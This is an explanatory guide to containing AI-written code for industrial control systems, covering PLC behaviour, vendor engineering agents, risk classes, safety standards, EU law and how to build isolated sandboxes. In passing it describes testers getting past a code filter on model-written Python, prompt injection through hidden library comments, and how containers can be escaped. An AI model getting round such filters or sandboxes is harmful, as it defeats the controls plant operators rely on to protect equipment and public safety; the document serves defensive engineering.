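# Sandboxing AI-Generated Code for Industrial Control Systems: Review Gates, Deterministic Boundaries and Their Limits

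## Industrial control systems and how AI-written code gets into them

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and networks that runs a physical process, such as a water works, a bottling line or a power station. It is a form of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, as distinct from office information technology. Small programs in the system control when a pump starts or a valve closes. For most of the field's history, control engineers wrote these programs by hand. Now a language model can draft one in seconds, and the plant's owner needs a way to decide whether the draft should be allowed to control real equipment.

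### From the sensor to the office

In a small water works with one tank, a sensor measures the water level and a pump fills the tank from a well. Both are wired to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that, many times a second, reads sensors, runs a control program and drives equipment. Operators mostly work through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software rather than at the PLC itself. The software shows them the state of many controllers and lets them send commands, such as starting the pump by hand. Its screens are called human-machine interfaces (HMIs). A historian, a database of time-stamped measurements, stores the sensor readings.

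People change the control program on an engineering workstation, the computer that loads programs into the controllers. It looks like an ordinary PC, and whoever controls it can change how the plant behaves.

The office network, which has email and internet access, is separate from the control network. A well-built plant puts a buffer network, called a demilitarized zone (DMZ), between them. The DMZ might hold a copy of the historian, so that office staff can query the copy without any office computer connecting to the original.

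Engineers usually draw all this as a stack of numbered levels called the Purdue model. The levels below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners abroad. The DMZ has no level of its own in that guidance, though many engineers call it level 3.5. Plants differ on where they put the engineering workstation.

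| Level | What sits there | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, well pump, chlorine dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA software and its screens |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Historian, often the engineering workstation |
| Between 3 and 4 | DMZ | Copy of the historian |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Reports, email, internet access |

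Two jobs at this plant show how much the stakes can differ. A manager wants a script that queries the historian every Monday and tabulates how much water the plant pumped. An operator wants the dosing pump, which injects chlorine solution into the water, to follow the flow rate instead of running at a fixed speed. The script takes data from level 3 and delivers a table to level 4, so an error would give its readers a wrong number. The pump change runs at level 1 and determines how much chlorine is in the water people drink.

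CISA says language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. A model's location is a poor guide to where its code runs, since a program written in a distant data center can end up executing at level 1.

### One scan of the controller

A PLC does not run a program once and finish. It repeats a scan cycle: it copies the sensor readings into memory, runs the program from top to bottom against that copy, sets its outputs, and starts again. Here is a program for the well pump in Structured Text, the text language for PLC programs in the international standard IEC 61131-3, with levels in meters:

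```
IF Level < 2.0 THEN
    PumpOn := TRUE;
ELSIF Level > 3.0 THEN
    PumpOn := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

Suppose the water has dropped to 1.99 meters. The controller copies that reading, the first condition holds, `PumpOn` becomes true, and at the end of the scan the controller switches on the output that starts the motor. If a scan takes 10 milliseconds, the water level has barely changed by the next one. With a net inflow of 20 liters a second into a tank with a floor of 10 square meters, the level rises 2 millimeters a second, so the climb from 2 meters to 3 takes 500 seconds, or 50,000 scans.

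During nearly all of those scans neither condition holds, so the program assigns nothing and `PumpOn` keeps its value from the previous scan. At 2.5 meters the pump may be on or off, depending on whether the tank was last low or last full, and the code and current sensor reading aren't enough to tell which. A program that keeps its state between scans is harder to test than a function that turns an input into an output, because the tester has to try sequences of inputs as well as single values.

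This also makes it risky to load a new version. For example, the dosing program might keep a running total of the day's chlorine and stop the pump at a daily limit. Depending on how the programmer declared that total and how the engineer loads the change, the new version may start with the old total or with zero. If it starts with zero at four in the afternoon, the limit will allow a second full day's dose before midnight, even if every line of the new code is correct.

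Restoring the previous version usually fixes a bad web release, but in an industrial control system it does not undo the physical effects of the bad code. At a water works, restoring yesterday's program takes perhaps a minute, while the chlorine that the bad version injected is still in the tank or already on its way to town. The old program also has to resume from a state it did not create, such as a full tank or a valve that is still opening or closing.

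If the level sensor fails and its reading falls to zero, the five lines above keep the pump on until the tank overflows. Yet the code compiles and does what the engineer asked for, "start below 2 meters, stop above 3". A language model or a tired person could easily write it.

### How AI-written code arrives

The simplest route is copy and paste. An engineer describes the job to a chat assistant, copies the answer into the engineering software and fixes it there. Siemens Xcelerator Community's *Meet Eigen Engineering Agent* (2026) opens by addressing readers who have pasted PLC code into a general AI tool and then spent half an hour fixing it. The post is marketing for a rival method, but its opening only works if readers recognize the habit. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), practitioners at an engineering firm, write in *Agentic AI in OT* that engineers and operators are experimenting with AI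 tools on their own, often without clear rules from their organizations. They don't say how many do this, and a count would be difficult because pasted code carries no mark of where it came from.

Pasting does have the accidental benefit that a person handles every line, though how much this helps depends on the person. *Engineering Copilot TIA* (Isoketo, 2026), a January 2026 slide deck on an earlier Siemens assistant, advertised that users had "no need to be proficient in SCL", Siemens's name for Structured Text. *Siemens engineering Copilot*, a guide from the outside trainer Antomatix, describes the same assistant's output as code for the engineer to paste, adapt, compile and download to the PLC after their own review. Together, these descriptions suggest that the person approving the code may not be able to read it.

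With agents built into the engineering software, engineers don't have to paste in code. An engineering agent is an AI system that writes, tests and edits automation projects in several steps by itself. Siemens showed a beta of its Engineering Copilot doing this at a trade fair in late 2025 (Automation World, *Siemens Demonstrates Generative AI Copilot to Automate Engineering Tasks*, 2025). It put the Eigen Engineering Agent on general sale on April 20, 2026 (Siemens, 2026). The agent connects to TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Siemens says TIA Portal has more than 600,000 users.

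Eigen works directly on the project, including its program blocks, data types, operator screens and the links among them. Siemens's product page lists writing and adapting code in SCL and in ladder logic (a graphical language that resembles relay wiring), generating tests, fixing compile errors, scripting operator screens, and configuring drives, hardware and networks. The list does not include loading a program into a running controller. The agent is a cloud service, according to Antomatix's *Siemens Eigen Engineering Agent*, so the computer that holds the project needs internet access, which is hard to reconcile with the network map above.

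Siemens says the engineer reviews the work after Eigen has split the task into parts, carried them out and evaluated the result against the project's requirements, repeating until the work is "ready for review". A Siemens workflow diagram shows the user reviewing generated code before importing it into the project. But an agent with direct access can also edit the project itself, and in that case the engineer reviews a change already in place. Antomatix set up a test of this kind by planting a fault in a conveyor program, `Start AND Stop` where the logic needed `Start AND NOT Stop`, and telling Eigen to find the cause but change nothing yet. The article doesn't state the outcome and refers to a video instead. The restriction on changes was an instruction in the prompt rather than a technical control. Both versions of the logic compile, so compiling the program would not reveal the fault.

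Antomatix also reports that Siemens does not guarantee that generated PLC code is completely correct, in syntax or in meaning, and requires engineers to check it. Siemens's marketing is more confident, claiming two to five times faster execution than manual work, up to 80 percent higher "solution quality" and 50 percent greater engineering efficiency, alongside pilots at more than 100 companies in 19 countries. These are Siemens's own figures, and the company does not explain in its April or June release how it measured quality. Siemens had dropped the "up to" before the 80 percent figure by June, but it was back on the product page in November.

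That June release (Siemens, 2026) matters more for anyone building barriers because it announced two additions to Eigen. Eigen can now take in electrical design files, detect inconsistencies, "resolve or flag" them, and create the matching devices and signal names in the project. It can also turn a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project within minutes. A reviewer who used to receive one block may now receive an entire project in which the agent has already resolved some discrepancies. In November Siemens presented TIA Portal V21.1. In this version, the source documents that AI systems can process also cover the hardware configuration, according to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*.

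Like Siemens, Schneider Electric (2026) advertises a copilot, which it says cuts engineering time by up to half. Payne (2026), in *Schneider Electric, Microsoft industrial automation AI*, reports that Schneider's agents check control logic in simulation before the logic goes to hardware. Rockwell Automation, a large American controller maker, has a copilot that writes both ladder logic and Structured Text. Rockwell Automation's *Maximize productivity with FactoryTalk Design Studio* explains that the cloud tool around the copilot can send a project to an emulator or download it directly to a physical controller, so generated code can reach a live PLC in a few clicks. In October, Rockwell Automation (2026) introduced FactoryTalk Conductor, which coordinates agents across its design, simulation and testing software, and which it plans to start selling in early 2027. Rockwell Automation (2026)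 expects engineers to "remain responsible for oversight, validation and critical decisions" as agents take on more complex work.

Of the ways AI-written code gets into control systems, a plant manager is least likely to know about general coding agents on an engineer's laptop. Claude Code, Codex and similar tools were made for ordinary software, but small connector programs now give them access to industrial projects. TiaCommander links several of them to TIA Portal through Openness, Siemens's own programming interface, and offers 230 actions, including deployment. Its developers have fully tested it with only one version of TIA Portal. TcKit's *AI-assisted development toolchain for TwinCAT 3 PLC engineering* does a similar job for Beckhoff controllers. Vendors are also moving controller engineering into general code editors, and any coding agent can work on a control program once it is a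 folder of text files. Siemens's *SIMATIC AX* puts PLC programming into Visual Studio Code, with version control and a command line, and Rockwell Automation (2026) has demonstrated a copilot in the same editor as the front end for controller engineering.

There is little evidence on real use from outside the big vendors. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent system whose developers used its capabilities on their own company's projects. PLC programming and debugging for these projects typically take about one person-month, and project reports showed an average saving of 45 percent in development time. One of the company's engineers had a customer's complete set of PLC programs written in a day, just before a holiday, and ready for use on site just after it. The paper presents this as a success, and it may have been, but it also shows how little calendar time may remain for checking. *Can AI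 Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a trial with industrial robot programmers, found that solutions improved between its two sessions, especially in following in-house programming standards, and that experienced engineers were not necessarily experienced in using agents. Robot programming is a related field, so these findings apply only loosely to PLC work.

### Sandbox, review gate, deterministic boundary

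A plant can put three kinds of barrier in the way of such code, and they act at different moments.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without reaching anything outside it. An agent or a person can write the dosing program there and test it on invented flow readings, and nobody is harmed even if it fails badly. The sandbox gives no protection once the code runs elsewhere.

A review gate is a point that code may pass only after a stated check, such as a compiler run or a simulation, or a person's sign-off. It applies at a handover, for example when a block moves from the sandbox into the project, or when the project moves from the engineering workstation into the PLC. The code is checked once at the gate, but a PLC with a 10-millisecond scan then runs it about 8.6 million times a day.

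A deterministic boundary is a fixed rule, enforced outside the AI model, that blocks a forbidden action whenever something attempts it, regardless of what the model writes. For example, a float switch that cuts power to the well pump at 3.5 meters would have prevented the overflow in the five-line program. Boundaries can also constrain the agent instead of the plant. *TIA-Portal MCP-Server*, another connector, works only if the user's Windows account belongs to a group named Siemens TIA Openness, so an administrator can block the connector by withholding membership, whatever anyone types into the chat.

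A restriction is a boundary if it would hold even when the model produced the worst text it could. "Change nothing yet" in a prompt fails that test. Some products are hard to classify. According to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, the copilot can explain safety-related code but cannot modify it. That restriction is a boundary if the surrounding software blocks the edit, but it is much weaker if the model has only been instructed to decline. Buyers should ask which method the product uses.

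On December 3, 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration in which an agent writes PLC code offline, in an isolated environment on a computer at the plant. Software outside the agent controls which files, networks, credentials and systems it can use, and denies access to anything the approved task does not require. These controls limit what the agent can access but do not check whether its code is correct, so they would not catch a misplaced decimal point in a dosing formula.

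Pasted code may bypass all of these controls because it comes from an unsandboxed browser window and enters the project through the engineer's own account. To catch it, a plant has to apply its gates to everything that enters the project, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

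## Deciding which checks a piece of code needs

The first step is to sort code by the worst thing it could change with the access it has, regardless of what its author meant it to do. If a plant checked every script as strictly as its emergency shutdown system, a weekly report would take as much work as a controller upgrade, and people would soon find ways around the checks.

### Five classes

No standard prescribes the five classes below. They run from the office down to the equipment.

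| Class | What the code can write to | Worst plausible result | Barriers it must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Analysis of exported data | Its own output files | A wrong number leads to a bad decision | Sandbox; a person checks some figures by hand |
| 2. Scripts that query live servers | Nothing in the plant, provided the account is read-only | A heavy query slows the historian and operators lose their trend charts | Class 1 barriers, plus network separation, a read-only account, and limits on query size and time |
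| 3. SCADA and operator-screen scripts | Setpoints, commands, alarm settings, whatever operators see | A wrong setpoint reaches a PLC, or a screen shows a stopped pump as running | Sandbox; network separation; trial on a test controller; an engineer's approval; limits in the PLC on the values it accepts |
| 4. PLC logic | Outputs that drive equipment | Overdose, spill, wrecked machinery, injury | Class 3 barriers, plus automatic code checks, a simulated plant, review by someone who can read the code, run-time limits and staged release |
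| 5. Safety logic | The automatic protection itself | The protection fails when someone needs it, and people die | Class 4 barriers, plus independent verification to a safety standard, or a ban on AI-written code |

A setpoint is a target or limit that operators can adjust, such as the level at which the well pump starts. A test controller is a real or software PLC with no plant attached. A simulated plant is a model of the equipment that responds to the program's outputs and sends back sensor readings. Safety logic brings equipment to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. It normally runs in a safety instrumented system, which plants keep independent of the ordinary controllers.

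Code is assigned the highest class that any part of it reaches. When Eigen generates a complete project from a description of a machine, the result may be mostly operator screens, but the controller blocks put the whole delivery in class 4. A plant can split the delivery and check the parts separately, as long as loading the screens can't also change the logic.

The scheme classifies code only by what it can write, so it leaves out the harm code can do by reading. A class 1 script that can't move a valve can still send everything it reads to an outsider. CISA lists network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams among the data with lasting value to attackers, so the export for a class 1 job should contain only what the job needs. Class 2 code can also do harm by reading too much. In a worked example about generator maintenance, CISA and its partners cap data collection at 80 percent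 of network bandwidth.

### Job A and Job B

Job A, the manager's Monday script, now also reads the pumps' electricity use and produces a weekly energy report. The script is class 2 if it queries the historian at level 3, and class 1 if it reads the copy in the DMZ or a file that the plant exports every Sunday night. The manager gets the same report either way, so the plant should choose the copy or the file. For AI systems, CISA similarly advises pushing data out of the control network and not giving the AI lasting access into it.

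Suppose someone then asks a coding agent to make the report more useful, and the agent adds the last of these three lines (`historian` and `scada` stand for whatever connection software the plant uses):

```python
rows = historian.read("WellPump.Energy", days=7)
report.save(summarize(rows))
scada.write("WellPump.StartLevel", best_level(rows))
```

The new line works out which start level would have used the cheapest electricity and sends that level to the well pump's controller. That moves Job A to class 3, although it is still a short script with "report" in its name that runs unattended on Monday morning.

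Suppose the plant has replaced the fixed 2.0 in the well pump program with an adjustable start level. One weekend the historian goes down, the query returns no rows, and `best_level` returns zero. The PLC program has no error, but its condition `Level < 0.0` never holds, so the pump never starts. With 2 meters of water in the tank and the town drawing 10 liters a second, the tank empties in about 33 minutes.

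A reviewer might spot the word `write`, but a library can contain the same call out of sight, so restricting the account's permissions is a more reliable way to stop it. If Job A logs in with an account that has no write permission, the third line fails, and the error in the log shows the plant that a script meant only to report has tried to write. The plant should also classify the script again whenever it requests a new credential or network connection. A line that writes back to the historian needs the same care, because operators and other programs may act on the stored values.

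Job B is the change that makes the chlorine dosing pump follow the flow rate. It writes to an output that drives equipment, so it is class 4. The core of it might be one line of Structured Text:

```
DoseRate := Flow * TargetDose / SolutionStrength;
```

With flow in cubic meters an hour, the target in grams per cubic meter and the solution strength in grams per liter, the result is in liters an hour. At a flow of 72 cubic meters an hour, a target of 1 and a strength of 100, the pump injects 0.72 liters an hour. If the flow meter reports the same flow in liters a second, the reading is 20 and the same line of code gives 0.2. The water then leaves with little more than a quarter of its intended chlorine, and bacteria may survive in it. The compiler doesn't catch the error, because the multiplication and division are valid whichever unit the meter uses.

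Job B could also fall into class 5 if the dosing program contains a cut-off that stops the pump when a chlorine analyzer reads too high, and the plant's hazard study relies on that cut-off to prevent an overdose. Anyone who edits the program can then break the protection, even if they meant to change only the formula. The plant should check for this before an agent opens the file, and move the cut-off somewhere the agent can't reach.

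### The December 2025 guidance

The closest thing to official advice on AI in control systems is the joint guidance that CISA published on December 3, 2025 with the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security center and seven other agencies, including the NSA, the FBI and their counterparts in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and does not override existing law.

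The guidance covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in OT. Most of its advice assumes a model that keeps working alongside the plant, such as one that reads vibration data and recommends when to service a generator. It also, unusually, gives ladder logic as an example of AI that does not learn, but logic-based automation is not its focus, and it says only that the advice "may also be applied" there. A PLC program that a model wrote but that now runs without the model is therefore outside the guidance's main focus, though the advice may still apply.

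Its best-known sentence, from a table of risks, is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can fabricate plausible but false answers. Read literally, this covers a model that decides during operation whether to shut down a boiler, but not one that drafts shutdown logic for an engineer to verify. The same reason applies to the draft, though, since it can also be plausible but wrong.

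CISA advises operators to begin on dedicated test equipment, where crude simulations allow quick repetition, then move to more realistic setups, including hardware in the loop, where a real controller runs against a simulated plant. Software controllers can speed this up when the physical effects don't need modeling. The system should go into the plant only after enough testing outside production, and CISA calls even that deployment "additional testing". This advice applies to Job B almost unchanged.

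The advice on human involvement depends on whether the AI only makes recommendations or acts on the process directly. For AI that only recommends, CISA suggests passing the recommendations through the plant's existing change management, the formal procedure for assessing, approving and recording changes. This suits an AI-written program, which is in effect a recommendation in the form of code. For AI that acts directly, the agencies warn that problems can grow before operators notice them. They also mention AI that is "actively updating control logic", which comes close to describing an engineering agent with permission to download to a live PLC. For such AI, they want safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state that give a person a point at which to step in.

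Some of the guidance has little to do with finished code, because a fixed program doesn't drift as training data ages, the way an AI model can, and an engineer can read it, unlike a neural network's weights. The agencies' advice to give each AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from any person's or machine's, is still worth following. When an agent edits a project through an engineer's account, the plant has no separate record of what the agent did.

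CISA also concedes that current AI standards mostly address office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure. A plant has to look elsewhere for binding rules, and the class largely determines which ones apply. Some rules cover a single industry. For example, NERC, the reliability body for the North American power grid, has a testing rule for changes to important grid systems.

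### Safety logic and the tool classes of IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Its third part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), covers software in safety-related systems and the tools engineers use to develop it. This coverage corresponds to class 5 in the five-class scheme. As a standard, IEC 61508 binds a plant only where a law, regulator or contract requires it.

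The standard sorts tools by the damage their faults could do, and a slide deck from the certification company UL (2024) describes the classes. T1 tools, such as text editors and design tools that generate no code, produce nothing that can end up, directly or indirectly, in the executable code. T2 tools help to test or verify, so a fault in one can hide a defect but can't create one. UL's examples include static analyzers, which examine code without running it. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can become part of the running program.

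A model that writes safety logic seems to be a T3 tool, because its output becomes the running program, while a model that only writes tests for that logic looks like T2. Both classes pose a problem for language models because, as the analysis tool maker AbsInt points out, T2 and T3 tools must have a specification that defines their behavior. A compiler can have one because its manual can state what each construct turns into, and the same source gives the same program every time. Developers usually build randomness into language models so that one prompt can produce different answers, and even with the randomness switched off, nobody could write down in advance what code a model will produce for a given request.

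Another reading of the standard treats the model as an author. Nobody qualifies an engineer as a T3 tool, although engineers' text also becomes running programs. On this reading, the process that the text goes through afterward is what counts. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lends this some support. It lists 16 properties that the standard calls for in safety software, beginning with completeness and correctness, and says they should emerge from a rigorous life cycle because nobody can simply build them in as features. Code generated from a single prompt therefore can't be assumed to have these properties, but a team might achieve them by putting the draft through the full life cycle.

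Treating the language model as the code's author seems the more workable of the two readings, but it stretches the analogy, because an engineer can explain why a line is there and answer for it later. The 2010 edition predates language models and doesn't settle which reading applies, so a plant that needs certification should get its assessor's view in writing before anyone generates code.

### Two EU laws

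Plants in the European Union face two laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. The AI Act's dates moved in July 2026, while the Machinery Regulation's starting date stayed where it was. As of December 2026 the relevant dates are these:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027 |
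| AI-specific safety requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | By August 2, 2028 |

The Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements for machines and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers' associations asked to delay its AI provisions by at least 24 months, but dropped that request in early 2026 and kept only a request to delay the cybersecurity provisions, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. Neither delay appears in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists changes up to July 2026. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, an autumn announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE, still gives January 20 as the start date.

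An outside body must assess any safety function that uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". According to the recitals in the Council of the EU (2023) text, such systems depend on data and are opaque, which can make harm more likely and more severe. The same recitals exempt software that can't learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A fixed block of Structured Text is exempt even if a model wrote every line, because the rule depends on how the software behaves when it runs.

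The rules on who counts as the manufacturer may matter more to a plant that uses coding agents. Anyone who builds a machine for their own use, or modifies one in a way that might affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) gives a new conformity assessment as an example of the consequences of a substantial modification. So an engineer who uses an agent to rewrite how a conveyor stops could make the plant the conveyor's legal manufacturer. The engineer could also do this by hand, but agents make it easier to make several such changes in a short time.

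The machine must also stay safe when another device connects to it, including a remote one. That requirement seems to cover a laptop running an agent, whatever code the agent writes.

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 months and changed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of assistance, optimization or automation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

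The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that acts as a pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk, but not one that forecasts electricity demand, since other systems handle the core safety functions. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk only if its operator is also officially designated a "critical entity", according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, so the same product could be high-risk at a large utility and unregulated at a small one. The law firm adds that systems already in use before December 2, 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2, 2030.

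Job A only produces a report, so it falls well short of the threshold. Job B's finished program multiplies and divides by a fixed rule, so it is hard to call it an AI system. The agent that wrote the program certainly is one, but it assists an engineer, and its mistakes can hurt someone only if they get through the plant's gates. If the plant let the agent load its own code into the dosing controller with no gate in between, the exception for dangerous failures might apply. That is an inference from the wording, since the Commission's examples include no code-writing tool.

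The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo" with no equivalent AI-specific rules for safety functions, which is partly right. Machinery makers will have no AI-specific duties on matters such as training data and quality management until the new requirements apply, though under the AI Act's original timetable those duties would not have started before August 2027 either. But outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions still starts in January. Neither arrangement addresses a fixed safety program that a model drafted badly, so the plant has to rely on its own barriers and whatever functional safety standard it follows.

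### Whether AI should write safety logic at all

Vendors differ on whether to let AI work on safety-related code. Rockwell's copilot can't modify it. Transforma, an AI extension to the Neuron development environment, generates Structured Text from structured safety requirements and can also produce the test cases, according to Computer&Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering*.

People who want an outright ban can point out how little there is to gain. Suppose the water works has three chlorine analyzers and wants the dosing pump to stop when any two of them read high:

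```
Trip := (HighA AND HighB) OR (HighA AND HighC) OR (HighB AND HighC);
```

An engineer can type the code for a cut-off in a minute. Choosing the limit and showing that the trip works with real wiring and analyzers takes far more effort, and a model saves little of that work. Banning model-written cut-offs also guards against shared mistakes. If one model writes both the dosing formula and the cut-off, a single misunderstanding about units can cause an overdose and disable the protection against it. Transforma's combination of code and tests carries a similar risk, because a model that misreads a requirement may write a test that passes the wrong code.

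The opposing view is that the rules should not depend on who wrote the code. Armenta's *AI-Generated Code*, an article for control engineers, argues that the same design reviews, simulations and acceptance tests apply whether a person, an AI or both wrote the program, and that the engineer stays responsible in every case. Safety logic already gets the strictest version of those checks, and it is often small enough to test completely. The trip above has three true-or-false inputs and no memory, so eight tests cover everything it can do, and if it passes them all, it makes no difference who wrote it.

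The argument for allowing AI depends largely on whether the verification is complete. If the trip is given a five-second delay and a reset button, the result starts to depend on the order and timing of events, so eight tests are no longer enough. The argument still holds if engineers can prove the program correct for every sequence. If they can only test a sample of sequences, they are relying partly on the model being right most of the time, and they would need to know how often it makes the kind of mistake that their samples miss. Even a complete proof only shows that the program meets its written requirement, so somebody still has to check that the limits in the requirement are right.

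For most plants, banning AI-written safety logic looks like the better default, though AI can still suggest extra tests and look for faults in logic that people wrote. A bad suggestion can waste time or create false confidence, but it can't put a defect into the program. A plant that wants AI-written safety logic should first have people write tests from the requirement without seeing the model's draft.

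A ban on AI-generated safety logic is hard to enforce, because pasted code looks the same as typed code. The plant can keep agents out by storing the safety project where their accounts can't open it, but this doesn't stop an engineer from using code from a chat window on another screen. The plant should therefore verify all its safety logic as though a model might have written it.

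## Building the sandbox

Code of every class starts in a sandbox, because an agent has to run what it writes. It compiles a draft, runs it, reads the errors and corrects it, perhaps dozens of times before anyone sees the result. On an engineer's ordinary computer, each run has all the engineer's permissions, including any connection to the plant.

Screening the code for dangerous commands is not enough. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes a tool much like Job A, in which a model turned plain-language questions about data into Python and the application ran it. The library behind the tool filtered out dangerous operations, but NVIDIA's security testers got past the filter and reported the problem in June 2024. The library's maintainers released a fix in July, and in November the testers showed that other ways around the filter remained. NVIDIA still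 recommends filtering as an extra layer, but treats all model-written code as untrusted and relies on isolation to contain it.

Isolation also limits the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a comment in a downloaded library. For industrial control systems, MITRE's *Application Isolation and Sandboxing* (2019) suggests restricting a script's access to accounts, services and the network, especially if its origin is unknown.

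MITRE, an American research organization, also uses "sandbox" for a protection built into a device. *Sandboxing*, an entry in MITRE's EMB3D catalog of threats to embedded devices, describes how this confines the user's program, such as a PLC program, by giving it only limited, supervised access to files, memory and network interfaces. This protects the controller from the program, but it doesn't protect the water, because a dosing program can cause a chlorine overdose using only the output it is supposed to control. The device's manufacturer has to build this kind of sandbox, whereas a plant can build a development sandbox itself, on a computer with no equipment attached.

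### Choosing the isolation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats isolation as three separate settings: which tools the model can use, whether its code can escape to the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. The options below differ mainly in how they protect the host. Even perfect host protection does not stop code from reaching other systems through an open network connection.

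An ordinary container is a group of programs with its own files and settings. It shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. One flaw in that kernel can therefore let code escape the container (*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, 2026).

Software such as gVisor adds a barrier by running a second kernel, as an ordinary program, between the container and the real kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on a healthcare deployment, reports that this adds roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20 to 40 percent overhead to sequential file reads. Neither matters much when the model takes half a second or more to reply. Compatibility is a bigger problem, because gVisor doesn't support every request a program can make to a kernel. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025)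 reports that gVisor therefore runs fewer programs than ordinary containers do, and that it isolates programs less well than a virtual machine does.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. Small ones, such as Firecracker's, leave out most of the usual simulated devices and start in a few hundred milliseconds, fast enough for *Tracekit Box* (2026) to give every job a new machine. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that the agent's code has the advantage of dealing only with the small machine's kernel, so it would have to break through the virtualization software to reach the host. The paper adds that security also depends on how well that software is built.

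A physically separate computer shares nothing with other machines except what people plug into it or let it reach by radio.

Isolation software has had flaws that let code out, so the host should hold nothing the plant would miss.

Siemens's TIA Portal and Rockwell's main engineering software run only on Windows and need a desktop, which rules out containers and the small Linux machines for most PLC work. A full virtual machine, which simulates a complete PC, can run both programs.

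| Isolation | Shared with the host | Windows engineering software | For a plant with few IT staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Kernel and hardware | No | Quick to rebuild; acceptable for class 1 scripts on a spare computer |
| Container with added kernel barrier | Hardware, and a narrower part of the kernel | No | Worthwhile if someone already looks after containers |
| Small virtual machine | Hardware, through virtualization software | No | Strong isolation, but someone must know Linux |
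| Full virtual machine | Hardware, through virtualization software | Yes | Familiar to anyone who can install Windows; returns to a saved state in minutes |
| Separate computer | Nothing, apart from cables, USB sticks and radio | Yes | Anyone can check the cables by looking; slow to restore |

A good option for the water works is to combine the last two and run a full virtual machine on a separate PC that never joins the control network. If the code escapes the virtual machine, it reaches a PC with nothing else on it. The same setup can serve both Job A and Job B, so the staff have only one system to learn. A larger company with its own software team might prefer small virtual machines for scripts and keep Windows for controller work.

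### What the sandbox must contain

An empty sandbox is safe, but an agent can't do much OT work in it. Job B needs the vendor's own compiler, because vendors' versions of Structured Text differ in their data types and built-in functions. A program that compiles with a free general-purpose compiler may fail to compile in TIA Portal, or may compile but behave differently.

The sandbox also needs a test controller. A software PLC is enough for most early work, since it runs the compiled program and lets the agent set the flow reading and watch the dose rate. At this stage, a short list of invented readings can stand in for the equipment, and a full simulated plant comes later.

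Job A needs a small database to stand in for the historian, with the same signal names but made-up values. The data should include the faults found in real data. For example, a six-digit electricity meter might read 999,950 kilowatt-hours one day and 12 the next because it passed its maximum and restarted from zero. The pumps used 62 kilowatt-hours, but a script that simply subtracts the first reading from the second will report minus 999,938. The engineer should also include a sensor stuck at one value, the repeated hour when the clocks go back, and a query that returns no rows, which emptied the tank in the earlier example.

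Licences are often the first obstacle. Engineering software may have a licence tied to one computer's hardware, so it can lose its activation when a virtual machine is rebuilt and looks like a new computer. A USB licence key or a licence server avoids this, but the server must be on the sandbox's own isolated network, because a connection to the company's server would be a route out of the sandbox. The plant should ask the vendor whether its licence covers a test machine and whether an agent may operate the software.

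A second difficulty with Windows-only software is that engineers operate it with a mouse, while agents work best with text files and typed commands. The agent needs a programming interface, such as Siemens's Openness, or a newer tool with a command line, such as SIMATIC AX. Otherwise an engineer has to import each draft by hand and paste the compiler's errors back, which is slow but workable for something as small as Job B.

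Old controllers are the hardest to sandbox. Software PLCs mostly simulate current models, and a plant may depend on a 15-year-old controller whose firmware, the built-in software that runs it, has no simulated equivalent. The best substitute is a spare of the same model with the same firmware, wired only to the sandbox PC. The engineering software should also match the plant's version. For example, older versions of TIA Portal can't open a project once it has been upgraded to a newer version. Some old tools also need a Windows release that no longer gets security updates, which is tolerable on a machine with no network.

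### Closing it off

After choosing the isolation method, the engineer installs and activates the software while the machine still has internet access, before adding any plant file or agent. The engineer then removes the network routes. Removing the virtual machine's network adapter from outside the machine is better than switching off networking within Windows, because code inside the machine might switch it on again. On a separate PC, the engineer also has to remove Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

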